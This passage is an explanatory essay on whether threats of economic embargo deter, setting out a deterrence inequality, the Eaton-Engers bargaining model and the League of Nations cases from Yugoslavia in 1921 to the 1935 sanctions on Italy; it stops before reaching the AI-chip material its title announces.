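# Whether Economic Embargoes and Access Restrictions Can Deter, from the League of Nations to AI Chips and Models

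## What an embargo threat must do to deter

An economic embargo is a government ban on trade with another country, either in all goods or in named ones. Athens cut off trade with Megara in the fifth century BC, and the quarrel helped to bring on the Peloponnesian War. The hope that the threat of an embargo alone might keep the peace took its modern form around 1919, when Woodrow Wilson wanted the new League of Nations to police the world with what he called an "economic, peaceful, silent deadly remedy". For decades governments seldom acted on this hope together. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner recounts that the United Nations Security Council ordered sanctions only twice in its first forty-five years, and then seven times in 1994 alone. People have disputed all along whether anyone believes such threats and whether carrying them out does any good,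 and the dispute now extends to advanced chips and AI models.

### Terms and aims

Writers often use the terms for economic pressure interchangeably. A boycott is a refusal to buy from or deal with a target, by a government or a private party. In December 1996, for example, the diamond company De Beers threatened to stop buying Russian diamonds unless Moscow gave it monopoly control over raw diamond exports. Writers between the wars often used "boycott" for any collective economic isolation. "Sanctions" is the broad term for economic restrictions with a political purpose, including embargoes and asset freezes. An access restriction limits a target's use of particular goods, technology or services, such as chips, rented computing power or AI models, and may leave all other trade unaffected. The imposer is a state that threatens or applies any of these measures, alone or as part of a coalition;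 much of the literature uses the term "sender". The target is the state or organisation whose conduct the imposer wants to affect.

Deterrence, one of several possible aims of an embargo, means preventing an act by threatening a penalty if the target goes ahead. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that since the late 1970s American law has deterred governments that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, because they expected sanctions if they did.

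Compellence means making a target stop or reverse something already under way. In 1991 the Bush administration withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to make it freeze new settlement building in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused, lost the election of June 1992, and by August his successor had agreed to the freeze.

Denial means withholding what a target needs to do something, whether or not the target changes its mind. The Western embargo on technology exports to the communist bloc, coordinated by a committee called CoCom, could slow Soviet industry without changing Soviet leaders' views.

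Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile of his research, lists South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that refrained from acquiring nuclear weapons, but both had already begun work on them, which makes their cases closer to compellence. The aims can also conflict. An imposer seeking denial should act at once, before the target stockpiles, while one seeking deterrence has to hold the restriction in reserve, because a penalty already in force gives the target no reason to comply if it cannot get the penalty lifted.

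### What the target has to believe

Rational deterrence theory boils the target's choice down to an inequality. In the form that the encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives, a threat works if its cost to the attacker, multiplied by the chance that the deterrer carries it out, exceeds the benefit of the act multiplied by the chance that the act succeeds. For an embargo the cost needs unpacking, because hardly any coalition controls all of a target's trade and hardly any embargo is tight. The target holds back if

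p × k × (1 − l) × C > B

Here p is the chance that the imposers carry out the embargo, k is the coalition's share of the trade that matters, and l is the share of that trade that leaks through smuggling, third countries or substitutes. C is the cost to the target of complete isolation. B is what the target expects to gain from the act, discounted for the chance that the act fails.

In a hypothetical case, the act is worth 100 to the target and total isolation would cost it 300. The coalition supplies only 60 percent of the trade that matters, and a quarter of that leaks through, so an embargo would cost the target 0.6 × 0.75 × 300 = 135. If the target puts the probability of an embargo at p, its expected cost is 135p. The threat deters only if p is above about 0.74, so a target that puts the probability at two in three will go ahead.

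| Coalition share (k) | Leakage (l) | Cost to the target if imposed | Chance of imposition needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 300 | above 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 202.5 | above 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 135 | above 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 90 | none is enough |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 90 | none is enough |

The bottom two rows matter most. Greater resolve can make up for a leaky or partial coalition only while k × (1 − l) stays above B/C, here one third. At or below that level, even an embargo that is certain to be imposed fails to deter.

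The arithmetic treats harm as proportional to the trade cut off, which is often wrong. Drezner cites a result from trade theory that a coalition can influence the terms of trade for a uniform, easily replaced good only if it accounts for more than half the supply. For such a good, 40 percent of the supply may give the imposers almost no leverage. But for a component that nobody else makes, losing a small share could stop a whole production line. The arithmetic also leaves out the target's ability to find other suppliers over time, which shrinks k and increases l.

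C depends on whose losses count. Rulers consider their own first, and some gain from sanctions. White household incomes in Rhodesia rose under sanctions while those of black families fell, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic used a UN embargo to steer scarce goods to friendly businesses. B is also hard to estimate. Drezner argues that a target facing an adversary worries that giving way now will weaken it in the next quarrel, so it concedes less than it would to an ally under the same economic losses. That worry belongs in B and can be large. The 1990 sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, yet Iraq did not give up any of Kuwait.

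The inequality also assumes that a target that holds back will escape punishment. Thomas Schelling insisted in "The Diplomacy of Violence", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that a threat needs a matching assurance: the victim must see that the pain depends on its own behaviour. The Center for a New American Security's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) lists this assurance as a condition of deterrence, alongside credibility and sufficient cost, and adds that people often overlook it.

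The formula can include the assurance by letting q be the chance the target sees of an embargo even if it behaves. Only the difference p − q then deters. In the example, a q of 0.2 raises the required p from 0.74 to 0.94. With a q of 0.3, the required p exceeds 1, so the threat cannot deter however firmly the imposers mean it.

### What the imposers have to want

The probability p is the target's guess at how likely the imposers are to follow through, so an imposer cannot set it simply by making an announcement. When the time comes, the imposers will carry out the threat if the value of stopping the act, plus the value of keeping their later threats credible, exceeds what the embargo costs them.

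Imposers have to carry out an embargo only after deterrence has failed and the act is under way. "The value of stopping the act" therefore has to mean the value of reversing it, multiplied by the chance that an embargo would reverse it. Suppose an embargo costs an imposer 40, reversal is worth 200 to it, and the embargo has a one in ten chance of success. The expected benefit is 20, half of what is needed to cover the cost. Credibility has to supply the other 20, or all 40 if nothing can undo the act.

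In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling put great weight on credibility. He was writing about nuclear war, but the argument carries over to embargoes. A state that drops one commitment suffers "the discrediting of other commitments", because its opponents revise what they expect of it elsewhere. The argument holds only if the opponent sees the cases as linked, which neither side fully controls. Whether opponents link economic threats in this way is an open question. Katja Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, studied whether large threatened costs are enough, or whether a target will stand firm against even a potent threat if it has reason to doubt the state making it.

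Schelling also pointed out that a threat can work even when carrying it out would badly hurt the threatener, provided the other side believes it. To make a threat believable, he proposed giving up one's own way out, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. The economic counterpart is a law that imposes sanctions automatically, and Miller credits congressional legislation with making the American nonproliferation threat credible. But Schelling doubted that most commitments are as firm as they look. Opponents will suspect that a government will reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance".

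Drezner describes another way an imposer could convince its target, though he doubts that it explains much. If imposers can bluff without consequences, their threats alone are worthless, but a measure that visibly hurts the imposer distinguishes serious imposers from bluffers. On this view, the harm to the imposer makes an embargo less likely to happen but more informative if it does.

In a coalition, each member makes this calculation for itself. A small member may benefit from a successful embargo whether or not it joins, and can take over the trade that the others give up. So k, like p, depends on the imposers' choices, and it can fall just when the threat must be carried out.

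### Why a costly sanction can still work

*Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1990) showed that a threat to impose a sanction can be credible even if the sanction would hurt its imposer, but only under demanding conditions.

Their game has two players. The target chooses how far to comply, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compliance helps the imposer but hurts the target. The imposer chooses a level of sanctions, which hurt both. If they play once and choose at the same time, the target doesn't comply and the imposer doesn't sanction, because each does better that way whatever the other does. Playing a fixed number of rounds gives the same result. In the last round, sanctions can't influence later behaviour, so nobody expects any. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

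If the relationship never ends, compliance is possible, as are many other outcomes, but only if the players let their choices depend on past conduct that no longer affects anyone's payoffs. When Eaton and Engers rule that out, there is again no compliance.

The imposer's threat works when a rule ties sanctions to the target's next move. In this version of the model, the players take turns, and the imposer sets a threshold. Sanctions apply whenever compliance is below the threshold and stop as soon as the target reaches it. The Jackson Amendment, for example, made normal US tariff treatment conditional on free emigration. Congress wrote the condition, and the executive applied it day to day. Under such a rule, the target can end or avoid sanctions by its own action, and the imposer has bound itself, if only until its next turn. This is enough that, in equilibrium, the target complies to some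 degree and the imposer never applies sanctions.

How far a target complies depends on who would suffer more from sanctions and who can wait longer. In one example, if the target doesn't comply at all, sanctions make it lose 1 per period and the imposer 0.5. As compliance rises from 0 to 1, the target's loss from sanctions falls by 0.5 and the imposer's rises by 0.5, because the imposer has more to lose. If both are equally patient and care about the future almost as much as the present, compliance rises until sanctions would hurt them equally. This happens at about one half, where each would lose 0.75. If sanctions hurt the imposer at least as much as the target even at zero compliance, the target could concede nothing.

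In a second equilibrium, the target concedes everything it can bear to, but this equilibrium exists only if sanctions are not too harsh. This is why Eaton and Engers write, in the abstract of the published version (1992), that sanctions that do less harm can sometimes be more effective. A target under very harsh sanctions would willingly honour a slightly softer settlement, and the imposer, knowing this, accepts that settlement rather than endure a fight over the last concession.

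Eaton and Engers acknowledge that Bulow and Rogoff reached a different result with another bargaining model. In that model, if seizing a debtor's shipments costs the creditors anything, the threat is empty and they will be paid nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an imposer can commit itself to carrying out a threat, even briefly. Eaton and Engers's model also has only two players, each of whom knows exactly what the other wants. It leaves out free riding among several imposers, which Eaton and Engers thought had undermined the sanctions on China of their own day, and groups inside a country, such as the American farmers who bore the brunt of the grain embargo against the Soviet Union.

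One-off acts are harder to influence. Eaton and Engers study an imposer that wants a single irreversible concession, such as the release of a hostage. The imposer can often get it, but sometimes only after a delay or a period of actual sanctions, and in some cases the target never gives in. They do not cover the reverse case, an irreversible act that the imposer wants to prevent, which looks worse for the imposer. Once a government has executed a prisoner, nothing it does next can earn relief, so the imposer is back in the one-shot game, where its only reason to carry out the threat is to protect its reputation.

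### Why success is hard to see

When a threat of sanctions works, no sanctions are imposed. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) sets out the usual sequence. The imposer makes a threat, and the target complies or stands firm. If the target stands firm, the imposer either backs down or imposes sanctions. If both sides have full information and the demand can be divided, sanctions should never happen, because either the imposer sees that the threat would fail and doesn't make it, or the target sees that it would succeed and gives way. In practice, sanctions happen because governments misjudge each other's resolve, cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, or are fighting over something that cannot be divided. Cases of imposed sanctions are therefore weighted towards those in which the threat had already failed. This is the selection effect, and Lacy and Niou reach the same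 conclusion with a model in which each side is unsure of the other.

Secrecy also makes threats hard to count. A government that yields does not want its public or its rivals to know, and the government that made the threat may want to spare an ally embarrassment or hide its own retreat. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the dataset that most scholars have used, and only 5 of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

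Deterrence proper is even harder to observe than a government quietly backing down after a threat. An explicit threat at least leaves a diplomatic cable in an archive, but a government that never acts because it foresees sanctions leaves no record and looks exactly like one that never wanted to act. Inaction alone therefore does not show whether deterrence worked, and counting every case of it as a success makes the claim that sanctions deter impossible to disprove.

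Miller avoids this problem by testing a prediction: if states fear sanctions, only those insulated from them should pursue nuclear weapons. In his data from 1950 to 2000, only insulated and inward-looking regimes have done so since the late 1970s, and sanctions then failed against them. This test is much better than counting non-events, because dependent states could have pursued weapons at the same rate as everyone else. It is still imperfect because he counts dependence on the United States for security as a form of vulnerability, and a state under American protection has less need of a bomb in the first place.

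Scholars also disagree about what counts as success, and their estimates vary widely as a result. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott graded outcomes on a four-step scale and found a success rate of 34 percent. Robert Pape re-examined their cases and accepted only 5 percent as successes. According to Brown's student thesis, Pape's test requires that the sanctions came before the change in behaviour and that no better explanation for the change exists. Bapat and colleagues use a looser definition that includes partial concessions and negotiated settlements, and they look at threats as well as imposed sanctions. Their success rate is between 40.8 and 56.3 percent, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*.

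Drezner argues that outcomes should be compared with what would have happened had the imposer done nothing, whereas many of these judgements compare them with the situation before the offence. He also quotes David Baldwin's remark that scores should reflect difficulty, as they do in diving. A small concession on a vital interest may be a bigger achievement than full compliance on a trivial one.

These counts have a more basic problem as evidence about deterrence. They mostly measure how often targets changed course, but successful deterrence leaves a target's behavior unchanged, so the percentages largely reflect compellence.

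## The case that the threat of isolation keeps the peace

When the founders of the League of Nations made economic isolation their first response to war, they had one large, recent example to go on, the Allied blockade of Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, and no figures on how often such measures succeeded. Most of them believed the blockade had decided the First World War.

### The blockade and its reputation

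Historian Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (a 2019 dissertation, published as a book in 2022) traces peacetime sanctions to techniques the Allies developed between 1914 and 1919. Britain could attempt a large-scale blockade because so much of the world's commerce relied on British services and supplies. According to Thomas Coffey's review of the book for the CIA (2022), London financed 60 percent of trade and handled two-thirds of marine insurance, while Britain ran 70 percent of the telegraph cables and controlled three-quarters of the coal that ships burned. A German purchase of Brazilian manganese ore could involve seven intermediaries in six countries, with the ore coming from a British-owned mine and London bankers handling the payments.

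At first the navy inspected individual ships it suspected of carrying contraband, and officials had to gather evidence on each cargo. Later the Ministry of Blockade used statistics instead. It estimated how much each neutral country had consumed before the war, assumed any imports above that level were bound for the enemy, and stopped them. Companies, ships and banks now had to prove their innocence to stay off the blacklist.

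*The Modern History of Economic Sanctions* (Farrell, 2022) cites estimates from Mulder's book that the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Central Europe through starvation and illness, and that 500,000 died in the Ottoman Empire. Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022) places the Ottoman deaths in Greater Syria.

Whether the blockade won the war is much less certain. Mulder gives it only a "supporting role", as Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* notes. Germany's food situation improved between July and September 1918, its war production was higher that year than in any earlier year, and its spring offensive nearly succeeded. Marjan Malešič's *Ekonomske sankcije Društva narodov* (2014), a Slovenian study of the League's sanctions, however, credits the blockade with a considerable part in Germany's defeat.

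In the 1920s few people on either side doubted that the wartime blockade of Germany had been decisive, and some Germans had reasons to encourage the belief. Nationalists used it to shift blame for the defeat from the army to the politicians, and Weimar politicians hoped it would reduce the reparations bill. The exaggeration probably made the threat of another blockade more frightening.

### A weapon meant to stay unused

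Before 1914, many people thought economic ties made a major war financial suicide for any Western power, as Luck recounts in *Economic Sanctions, Arms Embargoes, Diplomatic Instruments*. When war came anyway, reformers kept the premise that modern states could not do without trade, but proposed that governments jointly threaten to cut it off. William Howard Taft, the former American president, led one group of these reformers, the League to Enforce Peace, founded in 1915. He thought a boycott could be "a powerful deterrent weapon" and would probably make force unnecessary.

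In a 1919 speech in Indianapolis, which Malešič reproduces, Woodrow Wilson argued that a boycotted nation is close to surrender and that no modern nation could withstand the pressure. He added that the remedy takes no lives outside the boycotted nation. This moral argument also bears on the threat's credibility, because voters are more likely to support a penalty that doesn't put their own soldiers at risk. Wilson left out the merchants and workers who would lose their customers.

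Mulder finds that the most popular theory of sanctions in these years was deterrence. The threat of quick and universal material devastation was supposed to keep rulers and their populations peaceful, so that sanctions would rarely or never have to be used. Advocates were often frank about what they were threatening. Wilson called it "a terrible remedy". Arnold-Forster, one of the League's leading British supporters, wrote that the foreign secretary's pen would replace the bayonet, with "no distressing scream audible in Downing Street". The diplomat Harold Nicolson admitted that the blockade of Béla Kun's communist Hungary in 1919 was starving women and children, but still counted it among the "pacific means of pressure" that the Allies could not do without.

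### What Article 16 required

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, turned this theory into a set of obligations. The procedure, as the Covenant first laid it down, went roughly as follows:

1. Members agreed to submit their disputes to arbitration or to an inquiry by the League's Council. They also agreed not to go to war until three months after the ruling, and never against a state that complied with it.
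2. If a member went to war in breach of these promises, Article 16 treated this as an act of war against every other member.
3. The other members had to cut off all trade and finance with the offender immediately, and forbid dealings between their nationals and its nationals.
4. They also had to prevent dealings between the offender's nationals and those of any other state, including states outside the League.
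5. They promised to share the resulting losses and to support any member that the offender singled out for retaliation.
6. The Council would recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, and the League could expel the offender.

Article 17 extended the penalties to non-members that refused a peaceful settlement and went to war with a member.

If applied as written, these rules would improve almost every term in the inequality from the previous section. Universal participation would bring the coalition's share of the target's trade close to 100 percent, and the ban on dealings through outsiders would reduce leakage. Sharing the losses would make it easier for exposed members to take part. Because the duty was automatic, an aggressor could not hope that other governments would decide against imposing sanctions, and because it was immediate, the aggressor would have little time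 to find new suppliers. Schelling would later recommend this kind of binding commitment.

League members began to loosen Article 16 almost at once. In October 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on how to apply it. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article Amos Taylor wrote shortly after the Locarno treaties of 1925, describes them. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia wanted the Council alone to decide whether a state had broken the Covenant, and thought it dangerous to leave this to each government. The Dutch delegate insisted on national judgement. Britain's Lord Robert Cecil supported him, but held that members would be morally bound to act together once the Council told them the duty had arisen. Under the resolutions, each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and the Council could only recommend a plan and a starting date. The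 Assembly also allowed some states to postpone their measures if this helped the common plan or reduced their losses. Small countries had asked for such relief. Sweden feared that a blockaded great power might occupy a small neighbour to protect its supplies.

In 1924 Beneš tried to restore the automatic element through the Geneva Protocol, under which a Council decision would itself oblige members to apply sanctions. He told the Assembly that a state could previously escape by ignoring the Council's recommendation or because the Council failed to reach unanimity, and that "both these loopholes are now closed". But in March 1925 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, announced that Britain could not ratify the Protocol. He thought it unwise to take on new liabilities when the absence of certain great states had already weakened the League's machinery. The Protocol never came into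 force, so the defenders' two favourite cases took place under the looser rules.

### Yugoslavia, 1921

The Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes, later called Yugoslavia, did not accept the Albanian frontier that the great powers had drawn in 1913. From 1918 its troops held a line inside Albania. Albanian forces drove them off it, and in late October 1921 the Yugoslavs retook it. On 7 November the British government told the House of Commons that the Yugoslavs were still advancing (Hansard 1921).

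The same day, Prime Minister David Lloyd George telegraphed the League's secretary-general. He asked for an immediate Council meeting to agree on measures under Article 16 in case the Yugoslav government refused to meet its obligations or delayed doing so. He asked the Council only to prepare an embargo, but he did so publicly. *Situation in Albania*, a cable sent from Geneva a day later and held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports his request.

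The Yugoslav currency fell, and a loan the government was trying to raise in London came into doubt. A Yugoslav delegation hurried to Paris and accepted the essentials of the 1913 frontier, and the army withdrew. On 16 November, the Albanian delegate confirmed that the Yugoslavs were keeping their promises, and Britain dropped its request. Malešič notes that the Peterson Institute, which keeps a well-known list of sanctions episodes, counts this as a success even though the Council never formally adopted any sanctions.

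This is good evidence that an economic threat can hurt before anyone carries it out. Lenders and currency traders reacted before the Council acted. The new state needed to borrow in the same city the threat came from, so it faced an immediate cost, and it stood to gain only a strip of borderland. Malešič attributes the outcome to the target's vulnerability, the modest demand and the agreement among League members.

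But Belgrade was under other pressure besides Lloyd George's telegram. On the same day, Britain, France, Italy and Japan sent a joint note calling on it to refrain from military action. The note also mentioned Italy's strategic security, which a neighbour of Italy could easily read as a warning. The great powers' ambassadors had agreed on the frontier two days earlier, and their formal decision of 9 November included small corrections in Yugoslavia's favour. So Belgrade had a clear demand to meet and a small gain to show for meeting it. Because all this happened within a few days, nobody can say how much of the retreat was due to Article 16.

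The episode is also a case of compellence rather than deterrence. Article 16 had been in force since January 1920 and had not kept the Yugoslav army out of Albania. A specific threat from a major creditor made Belgrade back down after its troops had crossed the line. The standing threat may still have deterred other governments, but that would have left no evidence.

### Greece, 1925

On 19 October 1925 Bulgarian border troops killed a Greek officer and a soldier. Greece's ruler, General Theodoros Pangalos, gave Bulgaria 48 hours to apologise, punish the culprits and pay about $80,000. When Bulgaria did not, more than a thousand Greek troops crossed the border and advanced about eight kilometres towards the town of Petrich, as Cox (2023) recounts in *Greece Invades Bulgaria*. Bulgaria appealed to the League. Aristide Briand, the Council's president, reminded both governments that the Covenant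 bound them not to resort to war.

The Council met in Paris on 26 October. According to Time's *Greece War Averted*, it gave both sides 24 hours to leave each other's territory and 72 hours to prove they had done so. A cable in Papers Past reports that the Council first showed the text to both parties privately because the wording was so severe.

Two days later the Greek reply had still not arrived. The Council met in private and seriously considered sanctions under Article 16, "for the first time in the League's history", according to the Reuters dispatch in the Nelson Evening Mail's *Frontier Incident* (1925). Reuters understood that Britain, France, Italy and Spain had agreed to have their fleets ready to blockade Greece. Then the reply came, the Council found it satisfactory, and the Greeks began to leave. A League commission later blamed Bulgaria for the original shooting but Greece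 much more for the invasion, and Greece paid a penalty of £45,000, nearly three times what it had demanded from Bulgaria.

This was a less clear success for the economic weapon than later accounts often suggest. Bunk, for example, states that a warning like the one to Yugoslavia was enough to stop the fighting. According to Cox, however, the Greek attacks ended when Briand's demand arrived, which was before the session on Article 16, and sanctions proved unnecessary. The Council discussed sanctions in private, and it is unclear whether Athens knew of the discussion before it replied. Pangalos could still have guessed what would follow a refusal, so the threat may have worked without anyone stating it.

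He had other reasons to stop as well. Bulgarian resistance was stiffening near Petrich, and the League had just gained authority from the Locarno agreements among the European powers. The inquiry would also hear his complaint about the shooting. And the penalty under discussion was a blockade by four navies, which would have been as much a military threat as an economic one to a country with so much coastline and so many islands.

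The League's other uses of Article 16 in these years fit the same pattern. Early in 1923 the Council's president, René Viviani, warned Lithuania that it would face Article 16 if it kept breaking its armistice with Poland. But when Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu later that year, the Council took no action under the article, and the great powers' ambassadors arranged a settlement. Tocqueville 21 observes that all the interwar successes Mulder describes involved relatively weak regional powers. That record supports the claim that a united group of great powers could make a small, trade-dependent state give up a minor gain, which is narrower than Wilson's claim that no modern nation could resist.

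### "Boycotts and Peace"

The United States never joined the League, and by the early 1930s its absence was the biggest gap in the League's plan for sanctions. In August 1931, a month before Japan invaded Manchuria, the trustees of the Twentieth Century Fund, an American foundation, asked Nicholas Murray Butler, the president of Columbia University, to form a committee on the use of economic sanctions to keep the peace. *Boycotts and Peace* (1932) combined the report of the resulting Committee on Economic Sanctions with chapters by its members and outside experts.

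The committee proposed basing sanctions on the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, which the United States had signed. If hostilities broke out, the signatories would consult on how to cut economic ties with the aggressor. They would stop shipments of arms and other outright war goods, then take whatever further economic measures, short of force, seemed appropriate and practical in that case.

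In *Economic Sanctions* (1933), a review for The Spectator, the economist James Meade argued that a scheme of purely economic sanctions might bring in the United States. Americans had stayed out of the League largely because they disliked the military sanctions in Article 16, but many supported economic ones. League members were unwilling to use economic sanctions without America, since an embargo on almost any country would depend on American cooperation.

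The book also includes research on which countries an embargo could hurt. Those that could not make their own munitions were extremely vulnerable. Among those that could, some would run short of raw materials, while others would give way only if they lost their food supplies, which raised the question of whether starving civilians was a humane sanction. Meade thought the United States and, to a lesser degree, Russia were almost entirely self-sufficient and impervious to sanctions, and remarked that the book did not put much emphasis on this. The exception is serious because it means the scheme could not restrain its own most important member, or perhaps a country with Russia's resources.

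Two of the committee's legal researchers, Whitton and Gonsiorowski, had suggested amending the Pact to include a way of identifying the aggressor, so that sanctions would be certain, but the committee did not adopt the idea. Meade asked whether sanctions would give greater security if every country could still decide for itself who the aggressor was and what to do about it. The committee had in effect accepted a less certain penalty in the hope of wider participation. This was arguably sensible, since even a certain embargo might achieve little without the United States, but it gave up the certainty that the League's founders had relied on to make the threat believable.

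Meade also noticed that the losses would be uneven. Countries that sold mainly to the aggressor would suffer badly, while others could take over the aggressor's own export markets. The countries that gained might have to compensate those that lost, and a promise to consult would not settle how to do this. He still concluded that sanctions would probably work in most cases and offered a basis for international order that many Americans could accept.

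### The defenders' reply to the 1930s

Defenders of the theory can respond to the failures that followed by pointing out that governments never fully tried it. The great powers did not invoke Article 16 when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. They imposed no sanctions when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. League members did restrict trade with Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, but they left out oil, and Coffey notes that Mussolini later expressed relief at the omission. Farrell, following Mulder, thinks that a more ruthless and immediate programme might have changed the outcome.

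Some quantitative evidence supports this. Malešič cites a calculation by Cristiano Ristuccia that an oil embargo with full American participation would have cut Italian industrial production by about 80 percent by March 1936. The same work suggests that a League fuel embargo without the Americans would have had a negligible effect on the war in Ethiopia, because Italy could have bought from the United States and Germany instead. So a threat "in full" has to mean one that included the United States. Washington told the League that it would act independently, and Mussolini had little reason to fear an embargo that the United States had not agreed to join.

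## The case that embargo threats are empty

Sceptics answer that governments had a reason for never making the threat in full. A broader embargo hurts the target more, but it also hurts the countries imposing it more, so they are less likely to go through with it. Suppose an invasion is worth 100 to the country planning it. A ban on arms sales is almost certain to follow, but the invader would lose only 10. A total embargo would mean a loss of 300, but if there is only a one in ten chance of it happening, the expected loss is 30. An embargo between these two might mean a loss of 120 and have an even chance of happening, so the expected loss is 60. None of these threats deters the invasion, because each expected loss is less than 100, even though a total embargo would be ruinous if imposed.

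The cost of an embargo to the sender doesn't always rise with the cost to the target, though the sceptics assume it does. In 1921 Britain frightened Belgrade at almost no cost to itself, because the threat alone put a London loan in doubt. The sceptics' best cases involve bigger targets and higher stakes than this one.

### Whether to boycott Japan

Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. Chinese merchants, students and others had organised at least eleven boycotts against foreign targets by 1932, according to Heath's *China's Boycotts and the Emergence of International Sanctions Law*. After the invasion, some Americans wanted Western governments to boycott Japan.

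Opinion in the United States split over sanctions. John Foster Dulles, a lawyer who later became secretary of state, discussed the general question in *Should Economic Sanctions Be Applied in International Disputes?* (1932). Harper's ran an article that year called "The fallacy of the boycott". In the pamphlet *Are Sanctions Necessary to International Organization?* (1932), the political scientist Raymond Leslie Buell argued for sanctions and the philosopher John Dewey argued against them.

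An exchange at Harvard shows that people could expect an embargo to work and still oppose joining it. Professor Holcombe argued in a radio speech that the United States should join other nations in an economic boycott of Japan, and he was prepared to use force if it failed. *Altruism on the Air*, the reply in The Harvard Crimson, agreed that Japanese dominance in China would cause permanent ill feeling and that a worldwide boycott would probably succeed because Japan lived by foreign trade. It still opposed joining, calling it "most questionable" to endanger America's recovery from the Depression "from sheer altruism". It also argued that the United States had stayed out of the League precisely to avoid this kind of duty.

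A student editorial is weak evidence of what Washington would have done. But the editors had conceded everything that defenders of sanctions claimed about Japan's weakness without changing their minds. President Hoover objected because he feared that a boycott meant war. League members were unwilling to act without the Americans, and James Meade noted in The Spectator that many people in Britain strongly opposed any commitment to send forces into other countries' wars. Americans could therefore say that enforcement was the job of a League that was waiting for them to act. The League imposed no boycott, and Japan kept Manchuria.

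### The sanctions on Italy

Italy looked like a much easier target. *Efficacy of Trade Ban*, a newspaper cable of October 1935, reported the Financial News's estimate that Italy imported all its oil, cotton and rubber, 95 percent of its coal and 80 percent of its wool. Countries that stayed out of the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports. Mussolini had told parliament in 1934 that Italy would have to keep importing liquid fuel.

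Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, and the League declared it the aggressor four days later. Sanctions came into force on 18 November. As Ristuccia, in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, sets them out, League members agreed to:

- stop selling arms to Italy;
- refuse loans and credit to the Italian government and to Italian firms and individuals;
- stop buying Italian goods, apart from gold and silver;
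- stop selling Italy certain war materials that came mainly from League members;
- suspend their clearing agreements with Italy, under which two countries offset what they owed each other for trade.

Most members complied, but Albania, Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and four Latin American states opposed the measures. The United States, Germany and Japan were outside the League.

The League's list of war materials banned for export to Italy left out coal, oil, pig iron and steel. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* quotes Winston Churchill's complaint that the League had banned materials Italian metalworks hardly used, while still allowing steel billets and pig iron. He called the result "merely such half-hearted sanctions as the aggressor would tolerate".

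According to Baer's *Sanctions and Security*, League members thought limited sanctions against Italy had a fair prospect of success. They expected the war to last more than a year, which would leave time to add further measures, and they believed gradual pressure would give Mussolini a chance to reconsider while sparing their own trade. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the refusal to buy Italian goods would have exhausted Italy's foreign currency in roughly a year. But gradual pressure also gives the target time to prepare. Italy had begun stockpiling coal on a large scale at the beginning of 1934, and the state took over all coal imports in July 1935.

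Governments repeatedly considered an oil embargo. The British cabinet approved one in principle on 9 October. The Canadian delegate in Geneva, Walter Riddell, proposed adding oil and steel to the list, but his prime minister, Mackenzie King, promptly disowned him. Mussolini had many admirers in Quebec, where King's party had just won most of the seats. League members discussed the proposal on 2 November, postponed it until January and then dropped it as unlikely to work. Anthony Eden, by then British foreign secretary, tried again on 2 March 1936 and met fierce opposition in the British and French cabinets.

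Strang gives several reasons for the refusal. An oil embargo might have provoked Italy into attacking League members, and France wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Italy. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, so an embargo would have needed American help. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* recounts that Roosevelt had no legal power to help and that the Senate refused to give him that power. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

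These reasons conflict. If an oil embargo was useless without the Americans, Mussolini had no cause to go to war over it. Some of those leading the sanctions also feared what would happen if they worked. Ristuccia cites the historian Esmonde Robertson, who found that the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, often worried that Mussolini's fall would bring the communists to power. The British Admiralty thought that closing the Suez Canal to Italian ships would be enough to make Italy give in, but the ministers ruled this out because it risked war. In December 1935 Hoare and Laval secretly agreed on a plan to let Italy control large parts of Ethiopia. The plan leaked and the outcry forced both from office, but by then Mussolini had good evidence of the limits of what they would do to stop him.

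The sanctions did hurt Italy. Its coal imports fell from 13.5 million tonnes in 1935 to 8.7 million in 1936, although part of the drop came from Italy's own efforts to economize. In August 1935 Mussolini had ordered a halt to new building, and the construction index fell from 162 in 1935 to 92 in 1936. Metalworking and engineering expanded, however, and industrial production as a whole held steady. The mere expectation of an oil embargo helped push the Italian price index for oil products from 85 in June 1935 to 120 in November, though new taxes and a state import monopoly probably also contributed.

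Italy's weak point was its reserves of gold and foreign currency. British officials concluded after the war that Italy had escaped financial catastrophe by keeping access to key commodities and by winning before its foreign reserves ran out, according to Providence's *Relearning the Economic Lessons of Great Power Conflict* (2023). Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began. The League decided on 4 July to end the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July.

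### Would coal and oil have made the difference?

Ristuccia tested the common belief that the League failed because its embargo left out the goods that mattered. He imagined that members had also embargoed coal and crude oil from November 1935, and that every non-member except Germany and the United States had taken part.

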